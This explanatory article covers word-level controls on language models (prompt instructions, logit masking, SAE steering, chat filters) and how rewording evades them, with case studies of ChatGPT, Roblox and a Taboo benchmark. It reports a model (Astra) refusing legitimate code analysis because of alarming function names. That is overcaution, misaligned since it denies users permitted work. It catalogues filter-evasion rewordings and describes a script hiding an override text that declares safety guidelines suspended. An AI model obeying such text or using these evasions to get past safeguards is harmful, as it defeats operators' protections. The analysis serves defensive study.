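# Word-level control of language models and how rewording gets around it

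## What word-level control is and how rewording escapes it

Word-level control is any attempt to keep a language model off a subject by acting on particular words, or on the few internal features and directions that go with those words. An operator can tell the model to avoid a term, make the term impossible to produce, suppress the internal activity that accompanies it, or put a filter in front of the model that rejects any message containing it. The standard objection to all of these methods is that people can reword what they say. Rewording means any change to the text that keeps its meaning, such as using a synonym, misspelling the term, switching to another language, writing in code, or describing the thing without naming it.

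How easily rewording gets around a control depends on where in the computation the control acts, because a rewording that changes everything at one point may change little at a later one. For example, a company might want its chatbot never to discuss umbrellas.

### Tokens, scores and the residual stream

Before a language model processes text, a separate program called the tokenizer cuts it into tokens (words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary) and replaces each token with its number in that vocabulary. Each number selects a vector, and from then on the model computes with vectors. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "dogs", which one tokenizer keeps whole and another cuts into "dog" and "s", so that the model has to learn that the "s" marks a plural. A tokenizer learns its vocabulary from a body of text, and it tends to give common words their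 own tokens and split rare ones. One that learned from unedited web pages may even have a single token for the misspelling "teh". As a result, a rule that acts on tokens may have no more than a shared fragment by which to match "umbrela" to "umbrella".

The vectors next pass through the layers of a transformer, the network design behind most current language models. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) described the link between the layers as a residual stream, a running vector at each token position that starts as the token's own vector. Every layer reads from this stream and adds to it. Attention layers move information between positions, and feed-forward layers (also called MLPs) transform the vector at a single position. The stream is the sum of the starting vector and everything the layers have added so far, and does no processing itself.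 Because the layers change the stream by adding to it, an engineer can add a vector to it too.

At the end the model turns the final vector into logits, one raw score for every token in the vocabulary. If $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, the probability that the model produces it next is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

so a higher score means a likelier token. The system picks one, appends it to the text, and runs the model again.

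### Four places where control can act

*Don't Say It!* (Candussio, Padovani and colleagues, 2026) compares controls at three depths using the party game Taboo, in which a player describes a word without using five forbidden ones. The shallowest control is an instruction in the prompt to avoid the forbidden words, which the model can ignore. The second, logit masking, acts on the choice of the next token by setting a forbidden token's logit to minus infinity, which makes its probability exactly zero. This guarantee applies only to tokens. The deepest control changes the model's internal activations as it runs, to weaken the concept before the model puts it into words.

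The remaining option is a separate filter outside the model, which checks the user's message or the model's answer and either lets it through or stops it. The filter may be a plain word list or another language model. Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues (2025) describe using one model to moderate conversations with another as an industry standard in *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem*. An input filter has to handle whatever spelling the user chose, while an output filter handles the model's own spelling, which is usually more regular.

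### How a steering direction and a feature are built

Work on the internal activations needs some way to find "umbrella" inside a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers. A steering direction is the simplest. It is a vector that an operator adds to the residual stream, or removes from it, to change the model's behaviour without retraining. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) the vector came from a single pair of prompts, for instance one expressing love and one expressing hate, with the activations of the second subtracted from those of the first. Later work averages over many texts. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) gives the formula, which comes down to a difference between two averages:

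$$\mathbf{u} = \mathbf{m}_{+} - \mathbf{m}_{-}, \qquad \mathbf{m}_{\pm} = \frac{1}{n_{\pm}}\sum_{k=1}^{n_{\pm}} \mathbf{a}_k^{\pm}$$

Here $\mathbf{a}_k^{+}$ is the model's activation on the $k$-th of $n_{+}$ texts that show the concept, $\mathbf{a}_k^{-}$ is its activation on the $k$-th of $n_{-}$ texts that do not, and $\mathbf{m}_{+}$ and $\mathbf{m}_{-}$ are the two averages. The formula subtracts the average for the other texts from the average for the umbrella texts. The operator then replaces the activation $\mathbf{x}$ with $\mathbf{x} + \alpha\mathbf{u}$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. A positive $\alpha$ pushes the model towards the concept and a negative one pushes it away.

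Suppose each activation vector has two numbers, and the average is (3, 1) for the umbrella texts and (1, 1) for the others. Then $\mathbf{u}$ is the difference, (2, 0), and with $\alpha = -1$ an activation of (2.5, 4) becomes (0.5, 4). This lowers the number associated with umbrellas and leaves the other unchanged. But the difference between the averages reflects anything that separates the two sets, so if the umbrella texts also talk more about rain, $\mathbf{u}$ will partly represent rain too.

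*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) describes a complete set-up. The study split 100 items evenly between building and testing, took the mean difference at layer 40, scaled it to length one, and added $\alpha$ times the result at every token position during generation. It used layer 40 partly because the remaining half of the network could then act on the change. The model always produced its most probable token, so any difference between two outputs came from $\alpha$ alone.

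A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, gives a finer handle. It is a second network that rewrites an activation as a few active features out of many thousands, in the hope that each feature stands for one recognisable thing. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, who trained SAEs on Alibaba's Qwen3 models, write its two halves as

$$\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) = \sigma(\mathbf{W}_{\text{enc}}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}})$$

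$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{W}_{\text{dec}}\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$$

The encoder multiplies the activation $\mathbf{x}$ by a matrix, adds an offset, and applies $\sigma$, a function that in their version sets everything below a learned threshold to zero. What comes out, $\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})$, is a long list of feature strengths, nearly all of them zero. The decoder multiplies each strength by that feature's own direction (a column of $\mathbf{W}_{\text{dec}}$) and adds up the results to get $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$, an approximation of the original activation. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the number of active features:

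$$\text{loss} = \sum_i (x_i - \hat{x}_i)^2 + \lambda N$$

where $N$ is the number of features active on $\mathbf{x}$ and $\lambda$ sets how heavily each of them counts.

For the smallest Qwen3 model they studied, He and colleagues trained dictionaries of roughly 16,000 and 65,000 features, aiming for 80 or 160 to be active at once. In the smaller dictionary, 80 features is about half of one percent of the total.

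To suppress a word, Candussio and colleagues ran the model on a short sentence containing the word, took the single feature that fired most strongly on it, and steered away from that feature's direction. The method depends on that feature firing whenever the subject comes up. Feature absorption, in which narrower features take over some of a general feature's cases, can prevent this. Steering along one direction and suppressing a handful of features are both forms of sparse control, meaning that they act on very few directions or features compared with the many ways of expressing the content.

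### The ways to reword a remark about umbrellas

| Kind of rewording | Example | What a word list would need to catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Inflection | umbrellas | word stems in place of whole words |
| Synonym | brolly | a thesaurus |
| Misspelling | umbrela | tolerance for near matches |
| Lookalike letters | umbrellа, ending in a Cyrillic "а" | a table of characters that look the same |
| Unicode styling | ⓤⓜⓑⓡⓔⓛⓛⓐ | conversion of styled characters to plain ones |
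| Emoji | ☂ | entries for symbols |
| Translation | ombrello (Italian) | a list for every language the model can read |
| Another script | kišobran, кишобран (Serbian) | a list for every script as well |
| Encoding | vncsfmmb (each letter moved one place along) | a decoder for every code |
| Description | the thing on a stick that people open when it rains | no single entry would do |

Most of these are things people ordinarily do when they type, which is why Altıntaş and colleagues collected them. They had native speakers rewrite 40 easy questions in five languages with typos, missing accents, the wrong keyboard, romanised spelling, dialect, emoji and so on. Broomfield and colleagues add changes of capitalisation and tense, text in a picture, and text split over several messages. An operator could work down the right-hand column of the table, fixing one row at a time until reaching the last,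 though this would take some labour and cause some false alarms.

Rewording can also backfire, because the model may understand the reworded text less well. Altıntaş and colleagues measured this as the relative drop in accuracy, $(\text{Acc}_{\text{plain}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{reworded}})/\text{Acc}_{\text{plain}}$, averaged over 14 models that differed only in their tokenizer. In English the drop was 0.11 for spelling and grammar mistakes, 0.15 for noise such as typos, 0.24 for altered word forms, and 0.53 for Unicode styling. So a model that got 80% of the plain questions right would get about 71% right with spelling mistakes and 38% in styled characters. With XGLM's tokenizer, the drop for styling was only 0.11, because it converts styled characters to plain ones before it splits the text. That step would help a word list just as much. The 14 models are small (about a billion parameters)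 and had no instruction training, so the absolute figures are probably a poor guide to a current chatbot. Still, larger industry models showed only modest improvements on the same questions.

### Different tokens, much the same meaning

A model can cope with a misspelling such as "umbrela", even though it has seldom seen the resulting tokens together, partly because of a repair process called detokenization. Its early layers combine the pieces of a word into a vector for the whole. Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) tested this in *From Tokens to Words* by splitting words that normally have one token, such as "cats" into "ca" and "ts", and checking whether the vector at the last piece came closest to that of the intact word. In Llama 2 7B, a small and now old model, this happened for more than 80% of words at the best layer. When they added typos by swapping, deleting or inserting a character,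 the model matched about 40% of the damaged words to the original at the best layer, and 66% in at least one layer. The test examines only one vector at one position, so it can miss cases where the rest of the sentence makes the subject clear.

Busigin and Pinter (2026) found in *Inside the LLM Word Factory* that attention carries a weak signal from a word's earlier pieces to its last one, and that the feed-forward layer combines this signal with the last piece to form the word. They saw the same pattern in twelve models from eight families. The process sometimes fails. When they cut "advanced" into "ad" and "vanced", Llama 2 predicted nearly the same continuations as for the intact word, but when they cut it into "advance" and "d", the model treated the "d" as the start of a new word and predicted endings such as "raft". Their sample covers only English words that also exist as a single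 token, which they needed for comparison.

The evidence is clearer for whole tasks. In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) kept the text the same and changed only where the tokenizer split it, which separates the effect of the tokens from that of the spelling. Across 20 benchmarks, Qwen 2.5 7B kept 93.4% of its performance with random splits and 90.8% when the text was split into single letters. Llama 3.1 8B kept 87.7% and 79.4%, and OLMo 2 7B kept 73.1% and 62.0%. The models that did better on ordinary text also lost less. If that pattern holds, rewording gets easier as language models improve, because the models understand more of the reworded text while the word list stays the same. Robustness also differs between languages, according to the title of *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026).

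Zheng and colleagues also noticed that models treat oddly cut text as though it contained misspellings. A model without instruction training imitates the supposed mistakes and drifts into nonsense, while an instruction-trained one answers in normal, fluent text. An instruction-trained model may therefore answer a question about "umbrelas" with the word spelled correctly, so a filter on the output might catch a word that a filter on the input missed.

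Changing the script is a stricter test than adding a typo, because the two versions can have no tokens in common. Serbian speakers write in both Latin and Cyrillic letters, which convert almost exactly into each other. Karne (2026), in *One Language, Two Scripts*, ran 30 sentences through Google's Gemma 3 models in both scripts and compared which SAE features were active at the end of each sentence. He scored each pair by dividing the number of features active in both versions by the number active in either. The same sentence in the two scripts scored 0.58 on average, against 0.28 for unrelated sentences. A paraphrase in the same script scored 0.54, so changing the script altered the active features slightly less than rewording did, though the difference is too small to rely on with only 30 sentences. The overlap between scripts rose from 0.50 in the smallest model to 0.65 in the largest.

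This is somewhat encouraging for controls that act inside the model. A ban on the Latin-script tokens does not affect the Cyrillic ones, while a feature might respond to both. But if the two sets of active features are equal in size, a score of 0.58 means they share about 73% of their members, so roughly a quarter of the features changed although the meaning did not. Karne did not test which features changed or whether the shared ones drive the model's answers. An operator who relies on a single feature would need to know that it is one of the shared ones.

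### Coverage, over-blocking and a standard for both

Coverage, which statisticians call recall, is the share of all expressions of the unwanted content that a control catches. Over-blocking is stopping harmless text because it contains a listed word or resembles unwanted text. A ban on "umbrella", for example, also stops "umbrella organisation" and "umbrella term". Attempts to improve coverage tend to increase over-blocking. One of the bans that Candussio and colleagues tried removes every token that could begin a forbidden word, so if the vocabulary contains the token "um", the model can no longer use it to build other words. Broomfield and colleagues tested over-blocking with 1,200 harmless instructions that contain toxic words and another 1,200 that contain none. Comparing the two sets shows whether a safeguard reacts to the request or to the words in it.

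In the same work, Broomfield and colleagues propose a standard that word-level control fails, which they call strong structural safety generalization. A system meets it if, within a class of inputs that mean the same, a safe response to one input guarantees a safe response to the others. To make this testable, they pair two sets of inputs one to one, such as English requests and their Welsh translations. The pairing counts as structural if both members of every pair have the same meaning and the same harmfulness. A system passes for that pairing if the guarantee holds in both directions within every pair. To establish that two inputs mean the same, they accept a clearly specified transformation, such as translation, or a close match between numerical representations of the two texts, and they grant that no universal measure exists.

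A word list fails the requirement as soon as one listed word has an unlisted synonym. As a remedy, Broomfield and colleagues tried a guardrail that first rewrites the input as plain English, which changes the form of the request and does not involve the word list. However, the requirement covers only consistency, so a system that answered every harmful request would meet it, because it would give no safe response that could fail to carry over to a rewording. A system that refused everything would also meet it. The requirement therefore makes sense only alongside figures for coverage and over-blocking.

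### What happens when people try again

Nobody can list every way of mentioning umbrellas, so an operator must estimate coverage from a sample. The obvious sample is the messages people already send. An invented example shows what that sample misses.

Suppose 1,000 people ask the chatbot about umbrellas and the word list blocks 600 of them. Coverage on this traffic is $c = 0.6$. Now suppose that all 600 reword their request and half succeed, so $r = 0.5$. For a rewording to count as a success, the control has to miss it and the model has to understand it. Three hundred people get their answer at the second attempt, on top of the 400 whom the list never stopped, and the share of requests that the control prevents is

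$$c(1 - r) = 0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.3$$

The operator could lengthen the list until it catches 700 of the original requests, which raises the result to $0.7 \times 0.5 = 0.35$. Or the operator could leave the list alone and find a control that only a quarter of rewordings get past, which gives $0.6 \times 0.75 = 0.45$. The second choice looks somewhat better than it should here, because $r$ changes by 0.25 and $c$ by only 0.1. With equal steps of 0.1, the results are 0.35 and 0.36. A small cut in $r$ beats an equal rise in $c$ whenever $c$ is larger than $1 - r$, that is, when the list already catches a good part of ordinary traffic and rewording still works well. A system that met the requirement of Broomfield and colleagues for every rewording would have $r = 0$, so its result would equal its coverage $c$.

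Users' persistence changes the prevented share more than either improvement does. If only one in ten blocked users rewords the request, the list prevents $0.6 \times (1 - 0.1 \times 0.5) = 0.57$ of the requests, close to its measured coverage of 0.6. That may be enough for a company that only wants to keep casual conversation off umbrellas. If every blocked user makes up to three further attempts, each with an independent one-in-two chance of success, $r$ rises to 0.875 and the prevented share falls to 0.075. Real attempts are not independent, since people learn from a refusal and some controls catch a whole family of rewordings at once, so the true share could be higher or lower. The operator would measure the same coverage in both cases. Coverage measured on ordinary traffic reflects people who ask once, so it overstates the protection against people who try again.

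## Word lists in deployed chat products

### Names that ChatGPT could not write

At the end of November 2024, users of OpenAI's ChatGPT discovered that it could not write the name "David Mayer". When they asked for the name, the reply broke off with an error message. Cuthbertson (2024) reported in *ChatGPT refuses to say one specific name* that the chat then ended and users had to open a new one. According to a post on OpenAI's user forum, *David Mayer bug! Triggers error sending his name*, the error appeared both when a user typed the name and when the model produced it.

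A reply that breaks off partway suggests that a separate program was comparing the text with a list as it came out, and stopped everything at the first match. A model that has learned to decline a request usually does so in a sentence or two, and the user can go on talking to it. Logit masking would not cause an error either, because the model would pick the most likely token still available and continue, perhaps with a different surname.

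The forum user also inferred that the block was in the application around the model, because ChatGPT easily understood the name in an encoded form. This test is weaker evidence than the error message, because training a model to avoid a name might not stop it from responding to the encoded form.

OpenAI's explanation is consistent with a filter separate from the model. A spokesperson said that "one of our tools mistakenly flagged this name" and kept it out of responses. The company soon unblocked "David Mayer" but declined to say whether the block was related to the right to be forgotten, which lets people have a company remove their personal information.

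Other names stayed blocked. 404 Media reported the same error for Jonathan Zittrain and Jonathan Turley, two law professors who have written about ChatGPT. After the fix for "David Mayer", The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* still listed both of them, along with Brian Hood and David Faber. Particle.news' summary *ChatGPT's 'David Mayer' Glitch Resolved, But Broader Questions Persist* adds Guido Scorza. These reports describe December 2024, and OpenAI may have changed the list since.

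Turley's case suggests a motive, though OpenAI did not confirm one. In 2023 he complained that ChatGPT had invented a sexual harassment claim against him, set on a trip that never took place, and had cited a newspaper article that did not exist. A filter on his name prevents the model from repeating the accusation under that name, but also from writing anything true about his legal work. If the model identified him by his job and university instead, the filter would let the accusation through.

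Users soon found that the filter missed altered spellings. NDTV reported that ChatGPT replied to a question containing one and said the name was blocked because it resembled a sensitive or flagged entity. That explanation deserves little weight, because the model had no obvious way to inspect a filter outside itself and OpenAI said that the tool had flagged the name by mistake.

An easily evaded filter might still have served OpenAI's purpose. If OpenAI was worried that someone asking an ordinary question about Turley would read a false accusation, the filter had to catch his name in the model's output, and the model normally spells names correctly. Someone who disguises the name to get an answer already knows that something is unusual about it. The filter would work much less well if the aim were to stop determined users from discussing him at all.

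The harm to other people was substantial in either case. A news report in the AI Incident Database (2024) pointed out that hundreds or thousands of people are probably named "David Mayer". A teacher with a pupil of that name could not have used ChatGPT to sort a class list. Operators of some image generators also block names and face the same problem with people who share a blocked name.

### The Scunthorpe problem

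Word filters have blocked harmless text since long before chatbots. In 1996 the internet provider AOL prevented residents of Scunthorpe, a town in the north of England, from opening accounts because the second to fifth letters of the town's name spell an obscene word. The incident gave its name to the Scunthorpe problem, which arises when a filter looks for a string of letters anywhere in a text and blocks innocent words that contain it. If the company that wants no talk of umbrellas also bans the letters "rain", it will block messages about trains, brains and Ukraine.

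The usual fix is to match whole words only. A filter for "rain" then allows "train", but it also misses "rainy" and "raincoat", which the operator must add separately. Whole-word matching doesn't help people who share the name David Mayer, because their names match the listed name exactly. To tell them apart, a filter would need information from the rest of the conversation.

An invented example shows how the drawbacks grow as a list gets longer. Suppose the umbrella company receives 10,000 messages, of which 100 are about umbrellas. The operator starts with one word and adds four more entries. Each row gives the total for all entries up to that point.

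| Entry added | Umbrella messages stopped | Harmless messages stopped | A harmless message it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| umbrella | 60 | 5 | a question about an umbrella organisation |
| brolly | 70 | 6 | a message from someone with the surname Brolly |
| parasol | 75 | 9 | a recipe for parasol mushrooms |
| canopy | 77 | 29 | a question about the forest canopy |
| the letters "rain" anywhere | 90 | 329 | a request for train times |

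The list now has 90% coverage, but only about one in five of the messages it stops concern umbrellas. "Brolly", an early entry, caught ten more umbrella messages and stopped one harmless one, while the later entry "canopy" caught two more and stopped twenty harmless ones. An operator who starts with the most specific terms will eventually run into this problem, because the remaining words have more and more other uses.

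Neither total can go down as the list grows. If $S_w$ is the set of messages that contain entry $w$, then a list $L$ stops the union of these sets:

$$S(L) = \bigcup_{w \in L} S_w$$

A word list flags any message that matches at least one entry, so adding an entry never reduces the number of messages flagged. An operator who wants fewer false alarms has to delete entries, narrow them, or add exceptions, such as allowing "umbrella organisation" when "umbrella" is blocked. Exceptions work well for fixed phrases, but they also let people get the blocked word past the filter by using it in an allowed phrase.

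The share of correct stops falls as the unwanted subject becomes rarer. If only 10 of the 10,000 messages were about umbrellas and the filter's error rates stayed the same, the full list would stop 9 of them along with about 332 harmless messages, so about one stop in 38 would be correct. A list that seems acceptable on a test set where half the messages are unwanted can therefore stop far too many harmless messages in real traffic.

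Misspellings add few false alarms to a word list, because a string such as "umbrela" has almost no innocent use, but there are a great many of them. With the 26 letters of the English alphabet, 439 strings differ from "umbrella" by one missing, extra or wrong letter, or by one swap of neighbouring letters. A filter can match all of them with a single rule that tolerates one error. The same rule is much more troublesome for words as short as "rain", and swear words are often this short. For "rain", it matches 233 other strings, including "ran", "ruin", "pain", "gain", "rail" and "train".

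### Roblox's chat filter

Roblox, an online platform where people play games made by other users, has to block far more than a few names. Many of its players are children, and its live chat rules cover profanity, harassment and the sharing of personal information. For years its filter has replaced offending text with hash marks. Roblox combines written rules with trained models, so the filter was never just a word list, but much of what it did was find unwanted words in single messages.

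Kaushik, Hasan and colleagues (2026) studied how well Roblox's chat moderation worked in *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox*. Roblox offers no way to download chats, so the researchers recorded 336 hours of screen video on public servers of four popular games in 2024 and 2025 and used text recognition to extract the messages. This method recovered about 92% of the messages in a two-hour sample that they had transcribed by hand. They collected 2,040,839 messages from 105,214 users. Because Roblox filters messages before displaying them, the recordings contain what other players saw.

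The filter had masked part of 88,273 messages, or 4.3%. The share ranged from 3% in one game to 6% in another, and affected messages had 1.7 masked items on average. Often most of the sentence stayed readable, so its intent was still clear. In a harmless equivalent, "bring your ########, it's going to pour", the reader can easily fill in the missing word. Kaushik and colleagues found that the filter caught isolated explicit terms but missed unsafe content that developed over a conversation, including grooming, in which an adult slowly gains a child's trust.

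To find what the filter had missed, the researchers divided the messages into 38,856 conversations of about 50 lines each and had a language model, gpt-oss-120b, flag the unsafe ones. It flagged 7,254, about 19%. The study shows what kinds of content got through, but the 19% is not the filter's failure rate, which remains unknown. The researchers checked only a sample of the flagged conversations by hand, stopping when no new kinds of problem appeared, and one bad line in fifty could be enough for a conversation to count. The model may also have overlooked some unsafe conversations.

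Kaushik and colleagues also followed 94 users whose messages the filter had already masked, reading 12,612 of their messages. These users changed their wording after a block and refined their methods over time. They spread a remark over several lines, used code words and altered spellings, replaced letters with numbers (leet-speak), and sent messages to test what the filter would accept. This is direct evidence that people try again, which was an assumption in the earlier calculation of the prevented share. But the researchers chose users with a record of blocked messages, so the study does not measure how common such persistence is among players in general.

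The hash marks may even have helped players who wanted to get a message past the filter, because they show which word to change. Roblox regards the marks as a way to teach players which language it forbids, and they may do that for a player who swore without thinking.

In March 2026 Roblox introduced real-time rewriting of chat messages, according to its press release *Rethinking Chat for Fun, Gameplay, and Civility*. A language model replaces a message containing profanity with a polite version, so "Hurry tf up!" might appear as "Hurry up!". Everyone in the chat receives a notice that Roblox has rephrased the message, and the original still counts as a violation by the sender. The feature works in in-game chat between age-checked players of similar ages, in every language that Roblox can translate automatically.

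Rewriting a message is less disruptive than blocking it, since a player who swears while warning a friend about a monster can still deliver the warning. It suits profanity because the word itself is the offence, and the rest of the sentence is usually fine without it. Rewording a request for a child's phone number would not help, because Roblox wants to stop the request itself, and a politer version would be just as bad. Roblox has so far limited the feature to profanity and continues to block more serious content.

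The same announcement describes a change to the filter behind the feature. The filter previously combined rules that staff could update within minutes in response to news events with small specialised models, which Roblox trained on real and simulated messages with the help of a larger model. The small models are good at finding listed words but poor at recognising new expressions. Very large models reason better, but they are too slow to check every message in a live chat, and by Roblox's account their mistakes often add false alarms. Roblox now sends a message to a large model only when the small ones give an uncertain result.

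This arrangement saves time, but it depends on the small models being uncertain about the messages they are likely to misjudge. If players began to call umbrellas "mushrooms", a small model might pass "bring your mushroom" with full confidence, and the large model would never receive it. An odd spelling is more likely to make a small model uncertain, which may be part of why Roblox reports better detection of leet-speak and of what it calls more sophisticated attempts to get past the filter.

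Roblox says its new filter reduced missed cases of people sharing or asking for personal information by a factor of 20. In November 2026, a Roblox manager said the platform detects up to 98% of attempts to share such information in English, according to The National's *Roblox still lacks effective tools to moderate Arabic chat* (2026). If the two figures describe the same measurement, the share of cases missed fell from 40% to 2%. They may well come from different tests, though, and Roblox supplied both. Kaushik and colleagues collected their data before the change, so their audit cannot confirm either figure.

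Roblox published no matching figure for harmless messages that the filter blocks, but even a low rate would affect many people. The National puts the traffic at 6.5 million messages a day, while Kaushik and colleagues put it in the billions. If the filter wrongly blocked one message in a thousand, it would make 6,500 mistakes a day by the lower figure and more than a million by the higher one.

The announcement also reports that warnings and time-outs, which Roblox tested in 2025 before it had rewriting, reduced filtered messages by 5% and penalties following abuse reports by 6%. Filtered messages could have fallen because players became more polite or because they got better at avoiding the filter. The drop in penalties is somewhat better evidence for politeness, because those cases start with a complaint from another player and do not depend on the filter.

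The 98% applies only to English. The manager told The National that Roblox still has no effective tools for moderating Arabic, so it has switched chat off for all ages in the United Arab Emirates and some other countries. Chat in Saudi Arabia has been off since September 2025. In PocketGamer.biz's *Roblox says "chat will remain off"* (2026), the company's regional head gave no date for its return. Switching off chat blocks all unwanted messages, however they are spelled, but it also blocks harmless ones. Roblox evidently preferred this to a filter that fails in Arabic. An official of the UAE Child Protection Association told The National that companies should also test their safeguards in different Arabic dialects before they open chat to children.

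### A script full of alarming names

Someone who knows which words set off a safeguard can also use them to block other people. *Why Is This Fingerprinting Script Creating Bioweapons?*, published in October 2026 by a researcher who writes as veritas, describes a script that appears to do this. Fingerprinting scripts help a website tell one visitor's browser from another's. This one has the browser draw a picture and reads back the pixels, which differ slightly with the operating system, the graphics hardware and the software that controls it. veritas had visited 10,000 websites to collect such pictures and wanted to know where an especially attractive one came from.

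People who write these scripts often give the functions meaningless names to make the code hard to read. Some functions in this script instead had names about lethal doses of poison and medicine. A function's name normally has no effect on what the function does, so veritas suspected that the author had chosen these names to stop AI models from helping anyone analyse the code.

He then asked Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, to make the script readable, and explained that the names seemed deliberately misleading. Astra declined, citing safety risks around biological research. A second attempt with a setting called Daybreak Blue also failed. GLM-5.3, an open-weight Chinese model, complied with the same prompt.

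The function names may not have been the only cause. The script also contains a long string of invisible characters, which veritas decoded into a text declaring all safety guidelines suspended and demanding instructions for biological weapons, cyberattacks and other crimes. The text also mentions the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989, which veritas took to be bait for Chinese models, but this did not stop GLM-5.3. He did not test the names and the hidden text separately, and the post reports only one or two attempts per model, so it is unclear whether Astra reacted to single words, to the hidden demand, or to the script as a whole.

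The refusal has some justification, because a person who really wanted help with a poison could also claim that the alarming names meant nothing. A safeguard that accepted this explanation from everyone would be easy to fool. The argument is weaker here because the request wasn't for something dangerous. veritas wanted to know what a piece of code does, which depends on its operations, and the model could have examined those. Broomfield and colleagues collected harmless instructions with toxic words, which test for this kind of mistake. A trained classifier that judges meaning should in principle do better on them than a word list, though Astra's refusal shows that a capable model can still judge a text by its surface wording.

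The script may not be harmless. One part runs only outside a browser, and only if someone has set a particular switch on the machine. That part opens files in which programmers often keep passwords and settings, and it contains a command to download a program. veritas called the code seemingly malicious. In the portion he printed, however, the script does nothing with the files' contents, and the download address belongs to a range reserved for private networks, so this part could also be a decoy. An analyst would have to read the code closely to find out, and Astra declined to help with that.

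## Banning words during generation, tested with the game of Taboo

When ChatGPT's filter found a listed name, it cut the reply short. A control that acts while the model is writing can make it choose a different word and continue, so some of the meaning may still get through. The party game Taboo tests this fairly directly, because a second player has to guess the target word from the first player's description. The guess gives some indication of whether the meaning got through, and the description can be checked for banned words.

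Candussio and colleagues copied 194 cards from an Italian edition of the game and had two open-weight models write descriptions of up to 30 words. The models were Google's Gemma 3 4B, which is small, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which can reason in writing before it answers. The researchers ran gpt-oss-20b with and without that reasoning. For comparison, they also asked for descriptions using prompts that didn't mention any forbidden words.

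### One card under four controls

An invented example card in English has the target "umbrella" and the forbidden words "rain", "wet", "handle", "open" and "cover". A model that isn't given the forbidden words might write "a cover with a handle that you open in the rain so you don't get wet", which contains all five.

The lightest control is a prompt that lists the five words and tells the model to avoid them and any word from the same root. A model that follows it might write "a folding dome on a stick that keeps people dry in a storm", but the instruction can't prevent the model from writing "rainy". The study's prompt did not forbid the target word itself, because Candussio and colleagues wanted to see how often the models would reveal it.

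Logit masking needs some preparation. Before the model writes anything, a program reduces each forbidden word to its stem, the part that its inflected forms share, and to its dictionary form. It then bans every token that begins with one of these strings, and every token that one of the strings begins with:

$$B = \{\, t \in V : t \text{ begins with some } f \in F, \text{ or some } f \in F \text{ begins with } t \,\}$$

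Here $V$ is the vocabulary and $F$ is the set of stems and dictionary forms. The program masks every token in $B$ throughout the description, but not during any reasoning beforehand. On the umbrella card, the first half of the rule removes "rains", "rainbow" and "covered". The second half removes pieces such as "ra", but also some ordinary words, including "we", because "wet" begins with it, and "hand", because "handle" does.

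The second half is needed because the model could otherwise spell a forbidden word from smaller pieces, such as "rain" from "ra" and then "in". *Say Anything but This* (2026) points out that several different token sequences can produce the same text. Masking one of those sequences leaves the others available.

The number of tokens that must be banned to close this gap varies a lot from card to card. One real card has the target "accipicchia", an Italian exclamation of surprise, and forbids the phrase "per la miseria". The program treated "per" (for) and "la" (the) as forbidden stems and banned 2,171 tokens, including the start of "larghezza" (width). On average, it banned only 469 of the 262,145 tokens per card.

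Matching a string anywhere inside a token is even cruder. *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency* (2025) describes such a mask, meant to shorten a model's reasoning by removing words such as "wait" and "hmm". The method starts with 17 keywords and collects every token that contains one of them. The keywords include "now" and "any", so this rule alone would also ban "know" and "many", another example of the Scunthorpe problem.

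Backtracking avoids most of these false alarms by waiting for whole words. The model writes without restrictions, and each time it completes a word, a program compares the word's stem with the forbidden ones. If the model writes "a dome you hold over your head when it rains", the program finds the forbidden stem "rain", deletes the last word, and blocks that word's first token at that position only. The model then continues with its next choice, perhaps "pours". If it instead spells "rains" from smaller pieces, the program catches the finished word again and blocks the new first piece as well. The words "we" and "hand" remain available throughout, though generating the deleted words wastes some computation.

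SAE steering pushes the activations away from the feature that fires most strongly on each forbidden word. Candussio and colleagues looked for these features at layer 29 of 34, since later layers tend to carry more of a text's meaning, in a dictionary of about 65,000. While Gemma wrote its description, they changed the activation $\mathbf{x}$ at that layer at every step:

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + \alpha \lVert \mathbf{x} \rVert \mathbf{d}, \qquad \mathbf{d} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \mathbf{w}_j$$

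The vector $\mathbf{w}_j$ is the decoder direction of the feature for the $j$-th forbidden word, $\mathbf{d}$ is the average of these directions, and $\lVert \mathbf{x} \rVert$ is the length of the activation. Steering away from the words requires a negative $\alpha$. For example, with $\mathbf{d}$ = (0.4, 0) and $\alpha = -0.5$, an activation of (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (2, 4). The prompt in this condition does not include the forbidden words, so only the changed activations can steer Gemma away from "rain".

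Averaging weakens the push against each word. If the five directions have length one and are at right angles to each other, $\mathbf{d}$ contains only a fifth of each, so the push away from "rain" is a fifth of what it would be if "rain" were the only forbidden word. Candussio and colleagues report no value for $\alpha$, so it is unclear whether a stronger push would have worked better.

### How often forbidden words came back

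Candussio and colleagues counted a description as compliant only if it contained no forbidden word, no word with the same stem or dictionary form, and no mention of the target. The table gives percentages of the 194 cards. The categories of failure can overlap. With reasoning on, gpt-oss-20b sometimes used up its allowance before writing a description.

| Model | Control | Compliant | Forbidden word itself | Only a related form | Target given away |
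|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | none | 34.0 | 52.1 | 12.3 | 1.5 |
| | instruction | 91.2 | 2.6 | 4.6 | 1.5 |
| | stem mask | 98.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| | backtracking | 96.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3.6 |
| | SAE steering | 55.7 | 31.4 | 11.9 | 1.0 |
| gpt-oss-20b, no reasoning | none | 24.7 | 55.2 | 14.9 | 12.9 |
| | instruction | 72.2 | 16.0 | 8.7 | 3.1 |
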